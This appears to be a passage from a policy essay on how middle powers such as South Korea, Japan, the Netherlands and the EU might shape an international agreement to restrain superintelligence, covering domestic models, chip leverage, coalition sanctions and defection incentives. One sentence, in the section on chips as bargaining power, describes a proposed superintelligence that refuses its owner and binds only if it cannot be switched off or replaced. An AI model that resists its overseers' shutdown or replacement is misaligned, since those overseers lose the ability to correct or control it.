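When middle powers align with a superpower, they make an AI control agreement harder to start, because a superpower with reliable suppliers has less reason to accept limits. But if that superpower decided in favor of limits, it could bring its partners with it and help the agreement spread.

### Building AI at home

South Korea has gone furthest among the middle powers in building its own models. Its government supports competing domestic consortia and counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese ones. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories. Both countries still depend on the United States. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which are subject to US rules. The French developer Mistral also increasingly relies on Nvidia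 for hardware and on Microsoft for finance and customers.

Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, computing power and testing, while each keeps control of how it uses the results. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where a government may care more about who controls the software than about its price. Public bodies would be the first customers. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so even a small share would exceed the gigafactory subsidy.

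The plan would still need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings concedes that the most plausible European funds could supply only tens of billions. It cites two precedents. Airbus had binding orders from customers and a company responsible for delivery, and it succeeded. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had many members, but none of them was responsible for a product, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. ECFR is more ambitious and wants a club of middle powers to share the cost of frontier development itself and to try some methods that the leading companies have neglected.

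Forethought, a research organization, advises middle powers not to build frontier models, because catching up with the United States looks too hard. It recommends that they instead secure access by hosting American data centers, investing in AI companies and using AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive for the seller. Forethought hopes that much of the profit from AI will go to the owners of factories, brands and expertise, most of which are outside the United States.

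Brookings and Forethought both doubt that middle powers can match the leaders, so they disagree mainly about how much time there is. Noetra expects its first major model around fiscal 2028 and another around fiscal 2030, and the first gigafactories should open around mid-2028. If superintelligence arrives before then and makes the United States as dominant as Forethought fears, this capacity will come too late to matter. If progress is slower, having built some capacity will let a country switch suppliers, which it may be unable to do if it has only bought access.

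National capacity has mixed effects on an agreement. Each new cluster is another site to inspect, and a country that has paid for a laboratory has more to lose from a cap. But a shared testing center would let smaller members check the superpowers' claims about their models without relying on either superpower.

### Machines and chips as bargaining power

Some middle powers control inputs that frontier AI needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the chips, and South Korean companies lead in the high-bandwidth memory attached to them. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls this economic indispensability and counts it among the main defenses against coercion by great powers.

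Amadori and colleagues think that these countries could delay a superpower's AI program but not stop it, because the superpower could keep using the chips it already had and would probably develop its own supply chain within a few years. The threat is therefore most useful before anyone carries it out, and it becomes less useful as the United States and China build factories at home.

Forethought would have middle powers use the threat to bargain for access. If Washington refused to share its best models, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Later they might demand "kill switches", which would let them destroy American data centers if the United States withdrew access. If the United States were on course for total dominance, they should ask for a pause and for the built-in guarantee discussed earlier, a superintelligence that refuses to help its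 owner overpower other countries. According to the essay, this guarantee would bind the United States only if it could not replace the system or switch it off.

Brookings advises against using these industries to exert pressure, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Washington could also respond through its export rules, which already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. The Netherlands has never licensed ASML's most advanced machines for export to China.

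The same leverage can support an agreement or undermine it. Withholding equipment from both superpowers would slow the race, while threatening to supply China could help the trailing state catch up and make the leading one more anxious. Forethought also expects middle powers to have less influence the longer they wait, yet its plan has them wait to demand a pause until the United States is close to dominance, when they would have the least.

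### A coalition that does not wait for the superpowers

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. In late 2025, Amadori and colleagues proposed a way for middle powers to start without them. Co-author Andrea Miotti heads ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) agrees with MIRI that building superintelligence is in no country's interest.

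Under the proposal, members would accept a verification system such as the one in MIRI's draft and put pressure on everyone else to join it. The pressure would increase in steps:

1. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them.
2. If a non-member carries out dangerous AI research, members tighten the export controls and add targeted sanctions.
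3. If it continues, they move to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation.
4. In extreme cases, they may treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defense.

The agreement would set the red lines and penalties in advance, and all members would act together, so a superpower could not easily single out one of them for retaliation. It would take effect only once the signatories accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, so governments could sign early without facing a superpower almost alone.

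Each new member would increase the disadvantages of staying outside. Amadori and colleagues hope that a superpower would eventually join to isolate its rival, which would then have to join too. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could in principle threaten to use them, but Amadori and colleagues consider nuclear red lines too vague, and nuclear use too irreversible, for reliable deterrence.

The nearest thing to such a coalition is a much milder joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which the leaders of Norway and Finland launched on 21 September 2026. It asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and asks UN members to explore an institution that could verify compliance and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including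 those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. The call is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* explains, and does not define the thresholds.

Twenty-two countries have called for international oversight of AI in a statement whose organizers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek report on the launch. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he hoped to bring in the United States and China, and left the form of the institution open because some governments distrust the UN. The statement says that oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI between countries.

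Counting the whole EU, the first signatories have roughly a quarter of the world's output but less than a tenth of its people. To meet the proposal's population threshold, they would need India or several other large developing countries, which may care more about access to AI than about limits on it. Agreement among middle powers is also hard to take for granted. In GMF's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?*, Özgür Ünlühisarcıklı denies that a middle-power movement exists.

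*Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) suggests an intermediate step. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with the EU, would admit AI products to their markets only if the developers passed safety tests and independent audits. A company might accept this condition to keep its customers, but it is less clear that it would restrain a government that valued a decisive lead more than its companies' export income.

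### Could the members withstand retaliation?

A trade embargo by middle powers would at first hurt the United States more than China, because China already lacks the most advanced chips and machines. The United States might therefore see the coalition as helping China. Even the modest cooperation that Brookings recommends could lead the United States to put conditions on chip exports and cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors, or use its military alliances to discourage participation.

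MIRI argues that an agreement can work even if some countries don't join, as long as the members control advanced chips, the factories that make them, and cloud access. A coalition of middle powers could control the factories and much of the equipment, but only if the right countries joined. Taiwan and South Korea matter most for manufacturing, and both rely on the United States for defense.

In an online debate about the proposal, a critic argued that the United States would put pressure on members one by one. Suppose the coalition has ten members, and stopping superintelligence is worth 100 units to each. Each member adds 3 percentage points to the chance of success, so its membership is worth 3 units to it. If the United States offers one member a trade deal worth 5 units to leave, that member gains 2 units by accepting, but the other nine lose 3 units each.

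The author called this a good point and said the first version of the proposal had not dealt with it. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. In the example, if every remaining member imposes a penalty of 0.4 units, the first to leave loses 3.6 units, so only an offer worth more than 6.6 would tempt it. Each departure leaves fewer members to punish the next, so this threshold falls to 6.2 for the second departure and to 4.6 once only five members remain.

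His main answer was that governments must be deeply convinced of the danger. If a member valued success at 300 units instead of 100, its contribution would be worth 9 units to it, so an offer of 6.6 would fail even without a penalty. A government that expects an American superintelligence to end its country's independence, even if all goes well, has little to gain from American favors.

Three disputes in 2025 suggest that how strongly a middle power holds its position does affect how long it resists pressure. None of the three middle powers had a coalition behind it. In June, Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In September, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories, European carmakers began to run short of parts,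 and the Dutch suspended their order in November. Brazil, which was defending the independence of its courts, held out longer. The United States imposed tariffs of 50% on many Brazilian goods over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, but the courts convicted him anyway, and in November Washington exempted coffee and beef.

A superpower also has to believe that the coalition will carry out its threats. In *Extended Trade Dependence, Alliance Network Centrality, and Conflict Initiation*, Li and Yang (2025) study whether a state is less likely to attack a country if it trades heavily with that country's allies. They argue that such trade deters an attack only if the state believes the allies would cut it off. Members that had given way over a tax would struggle to convince a superpower that they would impose a full embargo.

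The critic also objected that leaders who expected superintelligence within two to five years would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage. The author agreed that trade measures might then fail, which is why the proposal includes self-defense. He thought extreme economic measures could at least slow the superpowers' programs and give middle powers time to prepare military deterrence. But relying on military deterrence brings back the dangers of a preventive attack, and the countries making the threat would be much weaker than their target. The proposal therefore looks most workable early, when the superpowers see less to gain from holding out, but middle powers may also be least convinced of the danger then.

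### When a signature follows the patron's

A state can sign an agreement against its patron's wishes if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss from punishment. Suppose signing is worth 3 units but carries a 25% chance that the state loses access to the patron's AI, and that it would lose 2 units for each month without it. If a replacement takes ten months, the expected loss is 5 units and the state does not sign. If it has spare computing power and open-weight models that it can use after four months, the expected loss falls to 2 units and it signs. Modest AI capacity at home, even far behind the frontier, can therefore free a government to take its own position.

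The patron must also value a middle power's signature. In 2026, several countries joined initiatives with very different sponsors, including Pax Silica, the US-led group for securing AI supply chains, and the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, none of them from the G7, founded the latter in Shanghai in July, according to Daily Sabah's *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*.

| Country | In Pax Silica | Founded the Chinese-led organization | Signed the Norwegian-Finnish call at its launch |
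|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Singapore, UAE | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan, South Korea, India, United Kingdom | Yes | No | No |
| South Africa | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brazil, Indonesia | No | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Australia signed a call that the United States did not, even though it depends on the United States for its security. That is evidence of some independence, but the call imposes no burden on the United States. Dependence may help explain why Japan and South Korea did not sign, although France, Italy and Poland, which are not all equally dependent, did not sign either.

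Britain's position is also hard to attribute to its patron. It did not sign the call, yet its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised at the UN to lead efforts toward a global agreement, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). On 12 November it agreed to work with Norway on AI security and international governance, as set out in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Within days it also joined the American declaration on supply chains, whose signatories promise to act together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology.

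Daily Sabah's commentator argues that countries can keep dividing their loyalties because Pax Silica deals with materials and the Chinese-led organization with rules. Washington may not allow it. In a draft letter that Reuters saw in August, the State Department wrote that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside" membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with its own. CNA reports that Kazakhstan's double membership had alarmed Washington. Because the draft does not name China, Brookings suggests that the rule could also apply to an independent group of middle powers. It is not known whether the United States sent the letter.

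A middle power is most likely to follow its patron in signing or refusing an agreement when the patron demands exclusivity, controls something the middle power cannot soon replace, and needs little in return. If the patron joins a cap, its dependents have more to lose by refusing than by signing. An agreement between the United States and China could therefore gain many signatories quickly, but if either country left, its dependents would have the same reasons to follow it out.
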